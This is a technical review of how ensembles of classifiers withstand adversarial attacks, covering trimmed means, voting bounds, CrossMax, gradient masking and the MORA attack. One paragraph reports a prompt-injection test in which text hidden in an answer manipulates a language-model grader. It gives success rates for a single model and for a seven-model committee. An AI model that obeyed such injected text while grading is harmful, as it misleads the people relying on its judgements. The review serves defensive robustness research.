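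A very accurate estimate of the honest average can still give the wrong class. *Robust Federated Inference* shows this with three members whose probabilities are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12-3\varepsilon,\ 3\varepsilon)$. Their average is $(\tfrac12,\ \tfrac12-\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon)$, so class 1 wins. The estimate $(\tfrac12-\varepsilon,\ \tfrac12,\ \varepsilon)$ is only $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ away, but it puts class 2 first. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the estimate is (0.49, 0.50, 0.01). Shrinking $\varepsilon$ brings the two arbitrarily close, but they still give different classes.

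A guarantee about the decision therefore has to involve the margin. Let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of the probabilities that all $N$ members would have reported for input $x$ without corruption. Its margin is the gap between its two highest classes. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of those uncorrupted probabilities across members, for the class on which they disagree most. According to Theorem 1 of *Robust Federated Inference*, no corruption of up to $f$ members can change the trimmed mean's decision if

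$$\mathrm{margin}\big(\bar h(x)\big) > 2\,\sigma_x\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\kappa N}+\sqrt{f}}{\sqrt{N-f}} .$$

The proof adds two errors. The term with $\kappa$ bounds the distance between the trimmed mean and the honest members' average. The term $\sqrt{f}$ bounds the distance between that average and the average of all $N$ members before corruption. The formula contains a factor of 2 because the leading class's score can fall by the total error while a rival's rises by the same amount. If the total error in each score is less than half the margin, the leading class stays ahead.

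For 17 members, the margin must exceed about 1.8 times $\sigma_x$ when one member is attacked and about 5.6 times when four are. If the margin is 0.6, the standard deviation must be below about 0.32 with one attacked member and 0.11 with four. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers inputs on which the members largely agree and the ensemble clearly favours one class.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so an input that fails it may still be safe. Suppose that, without an attack, each of the 17 members would give a probability of 1 either to the correct class or to a single rival class. If four members are attacked, the trimmed mean still picks the correct class when at least 13 members would have been right without the attack, but the theorem certifies the decision only when all 17 would have been. If one member is attacked, the trimmed mean requires at least 10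 such members and the theorem requires at least 15.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a correct decision, only the same decision that the plain average would have made without corruption. As a check, *Robust Federated Inference* varied how much the members' training data differed, and the trimmed mean's error fell as the average ratio of margin to disagreement rose. This trend is in the direction the theorem predicts, but the experiment does not test the theorem's constants.

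### Guarantees for a majority vote

A majority vote does not require estimating an average. The correct class wins if more than half of all members vote for it, however the others vote. If four of 17 members are attacked, nine correct votes from the other 13 are enough.

When the votes split between two classes, the size of the lead determines exactly how many switched votes the decision can survive. Each vote that an attacker switches from the leading class to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. A lead of 12 to 5 becomes 9 to 8 after three switches and is lost after a fourth. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies this reasoning to attackers who falsify labels in the training data. Each member learns from its own portion of the data, so each false label can corrupt only one member and switch at most one vote.

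These results assume a correct majority, and other results estimate how likely one is. The oldest of these, the Condorcet jury theorem, applies when an odd number of voters choose between two options, each is right with the same probability above one half, and they err independently. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists these conditions and notes that shared errors can reduce or even reverse the advantage of voting.

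Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, apply the same idea to attacked inputs. A Rashomon set is a collection of different models that perform almost equally well on the same task. If an attack fools each of $k$ members with probability at most $p<\tfrac12$, and the failures are independent, the probability that it fools the majority is at most

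$$e^{-k\,D(\frac12\|p)}=\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^k .$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The quantity in brackets is below 1, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of members. The bound is conservative. For 11 members and $p=0.2$, it gives 8.6%, while the exact probability is 1.2%.

Hsu and colleagues prove a second bound for members whose failures have a correlation of at most $\rho$. With $p=0.2$, the two bounds on the majority's failure rate are:

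| Members | Independent failures | Correlation up to 0.1 | Correlation up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.6% | 24% | 49% |
| 101 | less than one in a billion | 16% | 47% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% | 47% |

Even a modest correlation stops the bound from approaching zero, though the failure rate could still do so. *Odds Law* (2026) derives that rate for members that share a common cause of error. As the number of members grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the probability that the common cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right.

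For example, suppose an attack makes each member wrong 90% of the time on 15% of images, and each member is wrong 10% of the time on the rest. A single member is then wrong 22% of the time. Adding members lowers the ensemble's failure rate towards 15% but not below it, because voting corrects the members' individual mistakes but not the ones they share. If the attack left each member right more than half the time on every image, the failure rate would still fall towards zero, but more slowly.

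*Odds Law* also converts correlation into an effective number of voters, based on how much the vote share varies. At a correlation of 0.1, 17 members are worth about 6.5 independent ones, and adding more members can never raise that number above ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studies the same problem in panels of language models and estimates that nine judges are worth two independent votes, even though no attacker was trying to make them err together.

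### When every member receives the altered input

A designer can plan for an attacker who replaces the outputs of a certain number of members. An input attack has no such limit, because it reaches every member and the attacker can search for a change that affects many at once. The designer therefore needs to test whether $f<N/2$ holds instead of assuming it.

A version of the majority guarantee holds for input attacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves that a majority vote is stable if more than half of the members give the same answer to the original input and to every permitted alteration of it. The proof is a simple count. The condition is harder to establish, because showing that each of those members withstands every alteration is the problem of making a single model robust.

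Hsu and colleagues show how an attack on one linear model affects the others. A linear model scores an input by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, so its weights form a vector. If the attacker makes the change of length $\eta$ that most reduces one model's margin, the margin of another model with weights of unit length falls by $\eta\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. This drop is close to $\eta$ when the two models have nearly the same weights and zero when their weight vectors are at right angles.

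Diversity of this kind helps, but an attacker can still target several members at once. With nine linear models whose weight vectors have unit length and are at right angles to each other, an attacker who targets five can lower each of their margins by $\eta/\sqrt5$, or about $0.45\,\eta$. If the margins are equal, fooling this majority takes a change a little more than twice as long as fooling one model. Real networks trained on the same data are unlikely to differ this much, as their shared vulnerability suggests.

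A shift that all members share defeats robust averaging completely. If an attack adds the same amount to every member's output, the mean, the median and the geometric median all shift by exactly that amount. Jiang proves this for a broad family of rules and finds a close match in practice. A patch fixed in the robot's surroundings looks almost the same in every image, so it corrupts all the predictions in a similar way. Under the published patch attack, the mean and the median each succeeded in 19% of episodes, and their outcomes differed in only three of 200.

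Voting can still help when the formal conditions fail. Maloyan tested prompt injection, in which text hidden in an answer manipulates the language model that grades it. The attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against one small model, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% against a committee of seven different models. The jury theorem does not cover this case because Gemma alone was wrong more often than right under attack. Maloyan attributes the improvement to the committee's variety, but some of it may come from stronger models outvoting a weak one.

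## The ten-network experiment behind the claim, and its re-tests

Fort and Lakshminarayanan supported their argument that one member can dominate an ensemble with an experiment on ten image classifiers. Ensembles that took the mean or median of the members' logits lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, while one that used CrossMax kept some. When CrossMax was later attacked in a different way, it lost most of that advantage. The later tests also gave evidence on why the mean failed.

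### The experiment

Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They gave it a new final layer for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and trained ten such networks. Because the networks all started from the same pretrained weights, they probably shared more weaknesses than if each had started from its own random weights.

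The attack was Auto-PGD (APGD). Croce and Hein (2020) developed it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* because ordinary projected gradient descent often fails for avoidable reasons, such as a badly chosen step size. APGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

Another is the loss. APGD-CE, the first of the two versions in the experiment, raises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If a network's logits are very large, softmax pushes that probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. APGD-T, the targeted version, avoids this by raising the difference-of-logits ratio for a chosen target class $t$:

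$$-\frac{z_c - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\left(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\right)}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}, z_{(3)}, z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. The numerator is the ensemble's margin, and the denominator cancels the scale of the logits. APGD-T repeats the search for several target classes, and an image counts as broken if any attempt causes a misclassification. Against a mean of logits, APGD-T searches for the change that lowers the averaged margin most, without singling out any one member.

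Both versions belong to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls the de facto standard for measuring robustness. The other two are the targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack, which needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all cases but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

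Fort and Lakshminarayanan raised the attack strength in steps and compared the mean of logits, the plain per-class median, CrossMax and the individual networks. The mean and the median were more robust than a single network at every strength, but both fell to about 0% accuracy at the standard 8/255. CrossMax still classified some images correctly at 10/255. They report in the text that CrossMax was 17 times as accurate as the mean or the median at 8/255, but in the caption to their graph they give the same factor for 6/255, along with a factor of 12 on CIFAR-100.

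The reported factor is fragile because it divides by an accuracy near zero. Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, a public code repository that re-tests the method, puts the reported CrossMax accuracy at about 17%, which would put the accuracy with averaging at 1%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used 128 images for their quick evaluations. In a test of that size, 1% is about one image, and the factor would have halved if averaging had classified one more image correctly.

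The experiment did not test the max over members or the mean of probabilities, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan support their claims about those two rules only with argument.

### How CrossMax combines the members

CrossMax is inspired by the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders gain nothing by exaggerating, because the winner's own bid never sets the price. Fort and Lakshminarayanan treat the members as bidders and score each class by the second-highest value any member gives it, or more generally the $k$-th highest, so that one overconfident member cannot set the score alone. They also expect that as an attacker raises the $k$-th highest value, a different member will move into $k$-th place, and the attacker will have to start on that one.

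For ten equally good networks, they use the median. The table shows the full procedure for three ensemble members, the third of which is under attack. Class 1 is correct.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A, logits | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Member B, logits | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Member C, logits | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Mean of logits | 4.7 | **6.7** | 0.7 |
| A, minus its highest logit | 0 | −4 | −5 |
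| B, minus its highest logit | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| C, minus its highest logit | −14 | 0 | −15 |
| A, minus the highest value in each class | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| B, minus the highest value in each class | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| C, minus the highest value in each class | −14 | 0 | −10 |
| CrossMax score (median) | **0** | −4 | −1 |

The mean picks class 2 because of member C, and CrossMax picks class 1. Class 3 comes second under CrossMax although every member ranks it last. A formula explains this odd result. If $\hat z_k^{(i)}$ is a member's logit for class $k$ after the first subtraction, the CrossMax score is

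$$\operatorname{median}_i\, \hat z_k^{(i)} \;-\; \max_i\, \hat z_k^{(i)} .$$

A class scores well when its median is close to its maximum, meaning that the members agree about it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this so that a class would win through consistent support rather than one outlier.

The formula also implies that CrossMax follows an absolute majority of its members, whether that majority is right or wrong. If six of ten members rank a class first, each of the six gives it 0 after the first subtraction, which is the highest value possible. The class's median and maximum are then both 0, so its score is 0, and every other class scores below 0, barring exact ties between members. CrossMax can therefore protect an ensemble from up to four dominating members, but if six members agree on the wrong class, it offers no more protection than a majority vote.

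Fort and Lakshminarayanan also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. They tried each subtraction alone and both together in either order, at an attack strength of 4/255.

| Subtractions before the median | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain median) | 4% |
| Each member's highest logit | 4% |
| The highest value in each class | 0% |
| Member's highest, then class's highest (CrossMax) | 22% |
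| Class's highest, then member's highest | 0% |

The first subtraction removes the arbitrary constant in a member's logits. It changed nothing on its own, so the attack on the plain median probably did not depend on such constants.

The second subtraction does badly alone because it can fail without any attack. Suppose three healthy members give the correct class logits of 6, 6.5 and 7, and each gives another class a logit of 1. The correct class then scores 6.5 − 7 = −0.5, while the other class scores 1 − 1 = 0 and wins because its three logits are identical. Subtracting each member's highest logit first prevents this by setting all three values for the correct class to 0.

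A median taken after the first subtraction also follows an absolute majority, by the same reasoning as before. The 4% in the second row of the table therefore means that on the other 96% of the images, at most five of the ten networks still ranked the correct class first. An attacker could fool half of these networks at once with one small change to the picture, even at half the standard attack strength. The 96% includes any images that the ensemble got wrong without an attack.

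### Why an attack on CrossMax can defeat itself

The second subtraction appears to raise robust accuracy by 18 points, from 4% to 22%. Both versions output any class that has an absolute majority, so the gain must come from images on which no class had such a majority, or from images on which the attack failed to find a change that works. In the second case, called gradient masking, the defence hides the gradients that the attack needs, so the measured accuracy overstates the defence's robustness.

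CrossMax should produce gradient masking because the correct class's score stays at 0 under small changes to the image, as long as at least six of the ten members rank that class first. The attack therefore receives no gradient for lowering that score and can only try to raise the score of a wrong class. If all ten members rank the correct class first, a wrong class's score is the smallest of the members' margins against it minus the median margin. For example, if the smallest margin is 3 and the median is 5, the score is −2.

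An attack can raise this score to −1 by lowering the median margin to 4, which brings the ensemble closer to an error, or by raising the smallest margin from 3 to 4, which moves the most vulnerable member away from an error. The gradient combines both changes. If all the margins end up close to 5, the wrong class's score is almost 0 and the attack can barely raise it further, even though no member is about to misclassify the image. Without the second subtraction, the score is just minus the median margin, so the attack can raise it only by lowering that margin.

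The median is a lesser obstacle. Its gradient passes only through the one or two members in the middle, and these change from step to step. Fort and Lakshminarayanan count this moving target as a strength of the method, but it hinders both attackers and anyone trying to measure the method's robustness.

Masking has several known symptoms. One is accuracy above 0% at a limit of 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the whole image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a small network for reading ballot marks stayed 16% accurate under one such attack, and takes this as a sign that the attack was failing. *Adversarial Frontiers* warns that testing at a single fixed strength can make a model look robust when the attack has failed. Ensembles seem especially prone to this. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that leading attacks were unreliable tests of ensemble defences.

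### Jordan's transfer test

An altered image that stays within the permitted limit and fools a defence counts against that defence, no matter how the attacker found it. An evaluator who suspects masking can therefore run a transfer attack from a similar system with useful gradients. For CrossMax, the obvious substitute is the same ten networks with their logits averaged.

Jordan trained ten networks in a total of 47 seconds and combined them into two ensembles, one using CrossMax and the other using the mean. He ran projected gradient descent once against each ensemble, then tested both ensembles on both batches of altered images.

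| Attack computed against | Accuracy of CrossMax | Accuracy of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Mean of logits | 2.2% | 2.4% |

On images designed to fool CrossMax, the mean was right slightly more often than CrossMax. The simpler explanation is that the attack had produced harmless images. If the members had been badly corrupted and CrossMax had protected the ensemble, the mean's accuracy should have collapsed on those images. On images designed to fool the mean, accuracy collapsed under both rules, and the two differed by 0.2 points.

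Jordan's starting figure of about 78% is far above the roughly 17% he attributes to Fort and Lakshminarayanan. He suggests that their stronger attack, APGD-T, partly overcame the masking, while ordinary projected gradient descent did not. The result does not depend on this explanation, because the 2.2% comes from the second batch.

### The larger defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's headline results came from a larger system that includes CrossMax as one component. The system makes copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, and adds random noise, small shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour. A single 152-layer network processes all the copies together. Simple classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and CrossMax combines these predictions into what they call a self-ensemble. Three self-ensembles combined reached about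 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, with no training on attacked images.

The members of a self-ensemble are layers, which fail separately more readily than whole networks do. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final layer of an ordinary 152-layer network, most earlier layers still recognised the original class, and the target class's probability rose only in the last few layers. Attacks on early or middle layers had similarly local effects. This favours domination, because an attacker could corrupt a few late layers and leave the rest intact. In that network, the mean of the layers' logits lost its robust accuracy at around 3/255, about where the last layer alone did, while CrossMax kept some at 5/255. These results are consistent with the late layers dominating the mean, but also with masking, because the attack on CrossMax faced the same misleading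 gradients as before.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for masking on CIFAR-100, using a self-ensemble that had some training on attacked images. They replaced the final step, which here took the second-highest value, with a mean. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argue that accidental masking would have caused a much larger drop. But this variant kept the second subtraction and the random noise, both of which can mislead an attack, so masking could have affected it too.

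The same results indicate how noisy the measurements were. When the final step is a mean, subtracting each member's highest logit cannot change any prediction, yet measured robust accuracy was 40.6% without the subtraction and 48.4% with it. Evidently, a gap of about eight points in this test can arise by chance.

The defence's randomness obstructs an attack differently from CrossMax. The system draws new noise each time it processes an image, so the gradient for the same image varies between passes, and a single gradient may point in a poor direction. Attackers usually average the gradient over many passes with different noise and follow that average.

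In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used both remedies. They computed the attack by averaging gradients over the randomness and replacing CrossMax with a mean, then tested the altered images on the defence with CrossMax restored. The perturbation limit was the standard 8/255.

| | Robust accuracy at the start | After the changes to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | 10.9% |
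| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also looked for masking directly. They plotted the loss around attacked images, since a very jagged or flat surface gives gradient steps little useful direction. They then ran a unit test, which gives an attack a problem known to have a solution. The pass rate was 60%, but a reliable attack should pass almost every time.

Attacks on the defence tend to produce changes that look like the target class to a person, whereas attacks on ordinary networks produce what looks like noise. This seemed to favour the defence, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan conjecture that a model with this property will also be robust. The re-test suggests that a model can have the property and still lose most of its measured accuracy to a better attack.

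This defence kept 11% and 14%, whereas Jordan's ensemble fell to the level of an undefended one. A stronger attack might remove what remains, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

### The error in the first version, and Fort's reply

In their first version, Zhang and colleagues wrongly reported that robust accuracy fell almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the code that ran the attack in several rounds. Each round limited the change to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel value of 60 could therefore reach 68 after the first round, 76 after the second and 220 after the default 20 rounds.

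When Fort re-ran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. One of his examples had reached 83/255, which visibly damaged the picture. Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and his co-author Florian Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. The figures of 10.9% and 13.6% come from the corrected version.

Fort then ran his own attacks, within the proper limit, on a self-ensemble of all 54 layers of the 152-layer network that have classifiers attached. This was a stronger model than the demonstration version that Zhang and colleagues had used. He reports a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which does not conflict with their 13.6% because the models differ. Unless the true figure is well above 20%, it is less than half of the 46% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had first reported for a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble.

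Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. In a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the model had. If a change makes a picture look like something else to people, no rule for combining members should be expected to undo it. But two images and a restricted choice of answers are thin evidence, and *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) describes Fort's observations as "early indications". The observations also concern the larger defence, whereas ordinary networks like the ten ResNet-18s are known for being fooled by changes that people do not notice.

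### Domination or shared vulnerability

A plain median fell to about 0% along with the mean of logits. The median should have resisted if the mean failed because one member, or a small subset, outweighed the others.

This is a serious problem for the explanation, but it does not disprove it. The attack on the median was computed separately and had to fool about half the members to succeed. It shows that an attacker can fool that many at once, but an attacker facing the mean might still take the easier route of inflating a single member's logits.

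Jordan's second batch closes most of this gap, because he computed it against the mean and then tested it on CrossMax. If his code follows the published rule, CrossMax chooses the correct class whenever six or more of the ten networks rank it first. CrossMax was right on 2.2% of the images, so on at least 97.8% of them, five or more networks had stopped ranking the correct class first. Domination by four or fewer networks can therefore account for at most 2.2% of the batch, whereas the mean failed on 97.6% of it. The attack fooled more networks than beating the mean required.

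A simple model suggests why. Take ten linear classifiers whose weight vectors have length 1 and all point in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine of $\rho$ between any two. An attack of length $\eta$ on their mean margin lowers every member's own margin by

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1+9\rho}{10}} .$$

An attack on one member alone would lower that member's margin by $\eta$. The attack on the mean lowers all ten members' margins at once, each by 74% of $\eta$ when $\rho = 0.5$ and by 32% when $\rho = 0$.

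For one member to dominate, the members must differ in sensitivity as well as direction. If the weight vectors are at right angles and one is ten times as long as the rest, the same attack lowers that member's margin by about $9.6\,\eta$ and each of the others by only $0.1\,\eta$. That member can then decide the average while the other nine are nearly untouched. Such a difference is unlikely among ten networks with the same architecture, the same training data and a pretrained start, but it might occur among layers of a single network or models built for different kinds of data.

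Fort's other writing supports the first picture. In his post *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, he says one of the most striking things about adversarial attacks is that they transfer even between completely different models. His earlier paper *Multi-attacks* (2023) looked for single changes that would fool a logit-averaging ensemble on many images at once. In ensembles of up to ten small CIFAR-10 networks, adding members made the ensemble harder to attack. If inflating the weakest member's logits were usually enough, each new network would have given the attacker another candidate, and it is not obvious that larger ensembles should have held up better.

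The inference from Jordan's test has limits. CrossMax follows an absolute majority, but when the members split it can pick a class that few of them favour, because its second subtraction rewards agreement of any kind. Some of the 97.8% may be images that a majority vote would have classified correctly, because five networks were still right and the other five were divided among several wrong classes. Nobody can tell from accuracy figures alone how many such images there were.

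The test also records only the end of the attack. Projected gradient descent normally runs all its steps, even after the ensemble's answer has changed. One network might have shifted the average enough to change that answer early on, with the other networks' answers changing later. Jordan's figures would look the same in that case, even though a weaker attack would have made the ensemble fail because of a single member.

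## Input attacks that succeed while most members are still right

Jordan's figures don't show whether a single network had flipped the average before the other networks gave way. Researchers can check this by stopping an attack as soon as the ensemble errs and counting the members that are still right. Yu and colleagues made such a count with MORA (model-reweighing attack). Against ensembles that average the logits of eight networks, fooling two was usually enough. Yet in the same experiments, averaging logits was generally harder to defeat than majority voting, even though a vote fails only when at least half of the members are wrong.

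### Training members to fail on different images

For the ensembles in the count, several groups trained the members together, using methods meant to keep an image that fools one member from fooling the rest.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced one such method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), for ensembles that average probabilities. Every member should still rank the correct class first, so ADP makes the members disagree only about the wrong classes. For each training image it takes the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $M$, the diversity of the ensemble is

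$$\det\left(M^\top M\right),$$

the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 when they are all at right angles. If one member gives its leftover probability to "cat" and another gives it to "truck", a push towards "cat" that fools the first member may not fool the second.

Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity, together with the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is higher when the probabilities are more spread out. Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1, which makes their predictions identical.

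*Two is Better than One* (2025) instead writes the gradient alignment loss (GAL) with a penalty on the cosine between two members' loss gradients, averaged over all pairs. The cosine is 1 when the same small input change raises both members' losses fastest. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) explains that lowering the cosine shrinks the set of directions in which one change harms several members.

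DVERGE trains each member on adversarial images computed against the other members. *PubDef* (2023) describes this as cross-adversarial training with an extra loss that makes the members' internal features differ. A later method, TRS, drops that loss and penalises the similarity and length of the members' gradients.

### Why attacks on the combined output stall

An attack on the ensemble's output follows the average of the members' gradients. If brightening a pixel raises one member's loss and lowers another's by the same amount, their gradients for that pixel average to zero. The attack then has no direction in which to change the pixel, even though the pixel affects both members' losses. GAL and TRS make such cancellation more likely by design.

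Averaging probabilities adds another obstacle for the attack. With two classes, a member's probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)$ per logit of change in its margin. This is 0.25 for an undecided member and 0.0066 for one with a 5-logit lead, so the undecided member contributes about 38 times as much to the gradient. The attack can keep targeting members that are close to switching class, while the confident members, which keep the average high, hardly affect its direction.

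Yu and colleagues point out that an attack on the combined loss may fool most members and still leave the ensemble right. Such an attack can also make the ensemble wrong while most members are still right.

### How MORA chooses its steps

MORA is a version of projected gradient descent with a different loss. Each step goes as follows.

1. Run every member on the current image and combine their outputs. If the ensemble's answer is wrong, stop and return the image.
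2. Give a weight of zero to each member that is already wrong. Weight each of the others by how much the ensemble's margin would change if that member's margin changed. Yu and colleagues call this its "ease of attack".
3. Add up the members' weighted logits, and mix the total with the ensemble's own output.
4. Take a gradient step on the loss for this mixture, with momentum carried over from earlier steps.

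The loss in the last step is

$$L\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i z^{(i)}\big)+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(E),\;y\Big).$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the weight of member $i$, $E$ is the ensemble's output, $y$ is the correct class and $\beta$ sets the mixture. The function $\mathrm{norm}$ divides the scores by their margin, so the margin becomes 1. This prevents very large logits from flattening the loss.

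The weights depend on the aggregation rule. For the mean of logits, every member that is still right gets the same weight, because one logit of margin counts equally wherever it comes from. For the mean of probabilities, the weight of a member that is still right is proportional to

$$p_r\,(1+p_c-p_r),$$

where $p_c$ is its probability for the correct class and $p_r$ its probability for the strongest rival. Used directly, this formula would reproduce the imbalance described above, with an undecided member weighing 38 times as much as one that leads by 5 logits. Yu and colleagues divide the logits by 5 before computing the weights, which reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

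A vote has no useful gradient because small changes in a member's logits almost never change its vote. MORA divides each member's logits by 0.1 and replaces the vote with their softmax, which gives nearly all the probability to the member's top class but still changes smoothly. To compute the weights, it divides the logits by 10 and applies the formula for probabilities.

The basic attack tries five values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1, with up to 100 steps each. The full version adds 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, for a total of 1,400 steps.

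Yu and colleagues tested the parts of MORA one at a time. Reweighing the members lowered robust accuracy by up to 9 percentage points for votes and up to 2 for the mean of probabilities, but changed it by at most 0.3 points for the mean of logits. AutoAttack came within about 1.5 points of the full version of MORA on every logit ensemble in the main test. So an attacker does not need a special method to break a mean of logits, and MORA's main contribution there is the count of members that are still right.

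### Six of eight members still right

Yu and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate by the number of members that were still right, for ensembles of eight networks trained with ADP, GAL or DVERGE. The ensemble usually failed once two members were wrong if it averaged logits, three if it averaged probabilities, and four if it took a vote.

These numbers are consistent with the averaging rules. In a mean of logits, two members can outweigh six if their average lead for the wrong class is more than three times the others' average lead for the correct one. In a mean of probabilities, three members that are certain of the wrong class can outweigh five only if the five have an average gap below 0.6 between the probabilities of the correct and wrong classes, so the attack must have weakened members that it did not fool.

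An adversarial input has to deceive a majority of an ensemble's members when they vote, but not when the ensemble uses either kind of average. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) makes the common argument for ensembles that a majority must be deceived, which the count contradicts for both averages.

It is also the best evidence so far that a minority can decide an ensemble's output when the attacker changes only the input. But the minority was two of eight members, and the result may not carry over to other ensembles. ADP, GAL and DVERGE train members not to fail together, so more of them are right when the ensemble errs. Yu and colleagues did not include ordinary, separately trained networks for comparison. Their members were ResNet-20s, 20-layer networks that classify 32 × 32 pixel images and are far smaller than current image models.

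The graph also shows the attack's success rate for each number of members still right. It does not show how common domination is, because it omits the share of all failures in which six members were right.

Unlike the attacker Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe, MORA also does not concentrate on one network. It stops weighting a member as soon as that member is wrong, although the ensemble's output stays in the loss unless $\beta = 1$. An attack that did concentrate on one member might leave even more of the others right, or it might need a larger change to the image than the limit allows.

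### Why the mean of logits still did best

The table gives the robust accuracy of the eight-member ensembles under the full version of MORA. The perturbation limit was 0.01 for pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 2.6/255, a third of the standard limit.

| Training method | Mean of logits | Mean of probabilities | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| GAL | 30.7% | 27.4% | 20.2% |
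| DVERGE | 60.5% | 55.6% | 46.1% |
| TRS | 18.2% | 15.6% | 10.7% |

Across all 12 cases, which include the ensembles of three and five members, the mean of logits was the most robust rule in 10 and the vote was the least robust in 9. The exceptions were all ensembles with less than 2% accuracy under every rule.

Yu and colleagues call the result surprising but do not explain it. One explanation is that the number of members an attacker has to fool is a poor guide to how much the attacker has to change the image. A vote counts a barely wrong member as fully wrong, however firmly the other members are right. With a mean of logits, the attacker still has to overcome the margins of the members that are right.

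In the earlier example of nine linear classifiers, with weight vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, the mean is harder to defeat than the vote. If each classifier has a margin of $m$, defeating the vote takes a change of about $2.2\,m$, while bringing the mean margin to zero takes $3\,m$.

Now suppose one weight vector is ten times as long, so that its classifier is ten times as sensitive, but its margin is still $m$. The vote is then much safer than the mean, because flipping the vote still takes an input change of about $2\,m$, while flipping the mean now takes only $0.87\,m$. When the mean flips, the sensitive classifier is wrong by $7.3\,m$, which cancels out the other eight, even though each of them is right by $0.92\,m$.

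In this model, averaging logits is better than voting when the members are about equally sensitive, but worse when one of them is much more sensitive than the rest. The members of Yu and colleagues' ensembles shared an architecture and training method, so they were probably closer to being equally sensitive.

No rule kept these ensembles accurate under a stronger attack. At a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255, robust accuracy was 2% or less for 27 of the 36 combinations of training method, size and rule. The main exception was DVERGE with eight members, which kept 23.3% with the mean of logits, 16.9% with the mean of probabilities and 11.5% with a vote. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its training on adversarial images, which takes about five times as much compute as ADP's training. At 0.03, just under the standard 8/255, all 36 were below 5%.

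The original evaluations had reported much higher robust accuracy. For three-member ADP ensembles, for example, the reported figure at 0.01 was 29.1%, and MORA reduced it to 0.3%.

Yu and colleagues also tested DVERGE networks with full adversarial training, in which each network also learns from attacks on itself. At 0.03, ensembles of three still kept about 43% when averaging either logits or probabilities, and 38% when voting. With eight members, the figures fell to 39% for both kinds of averaging and 34% for voting, so adding members made these ensembles slightly weaker.

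### One weak network in a sum of three

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found the opposite result on voting in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*. They also used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, but combined networks trained with different methods. One, which they call PGD, is the original method of Mądry and colleagues. The other two, TRADES and MART, use losses that balance accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. Under AutoAttack, the PGD network was the weakest, with a robust accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 54.1% for TRADES and 54.9% for MART.

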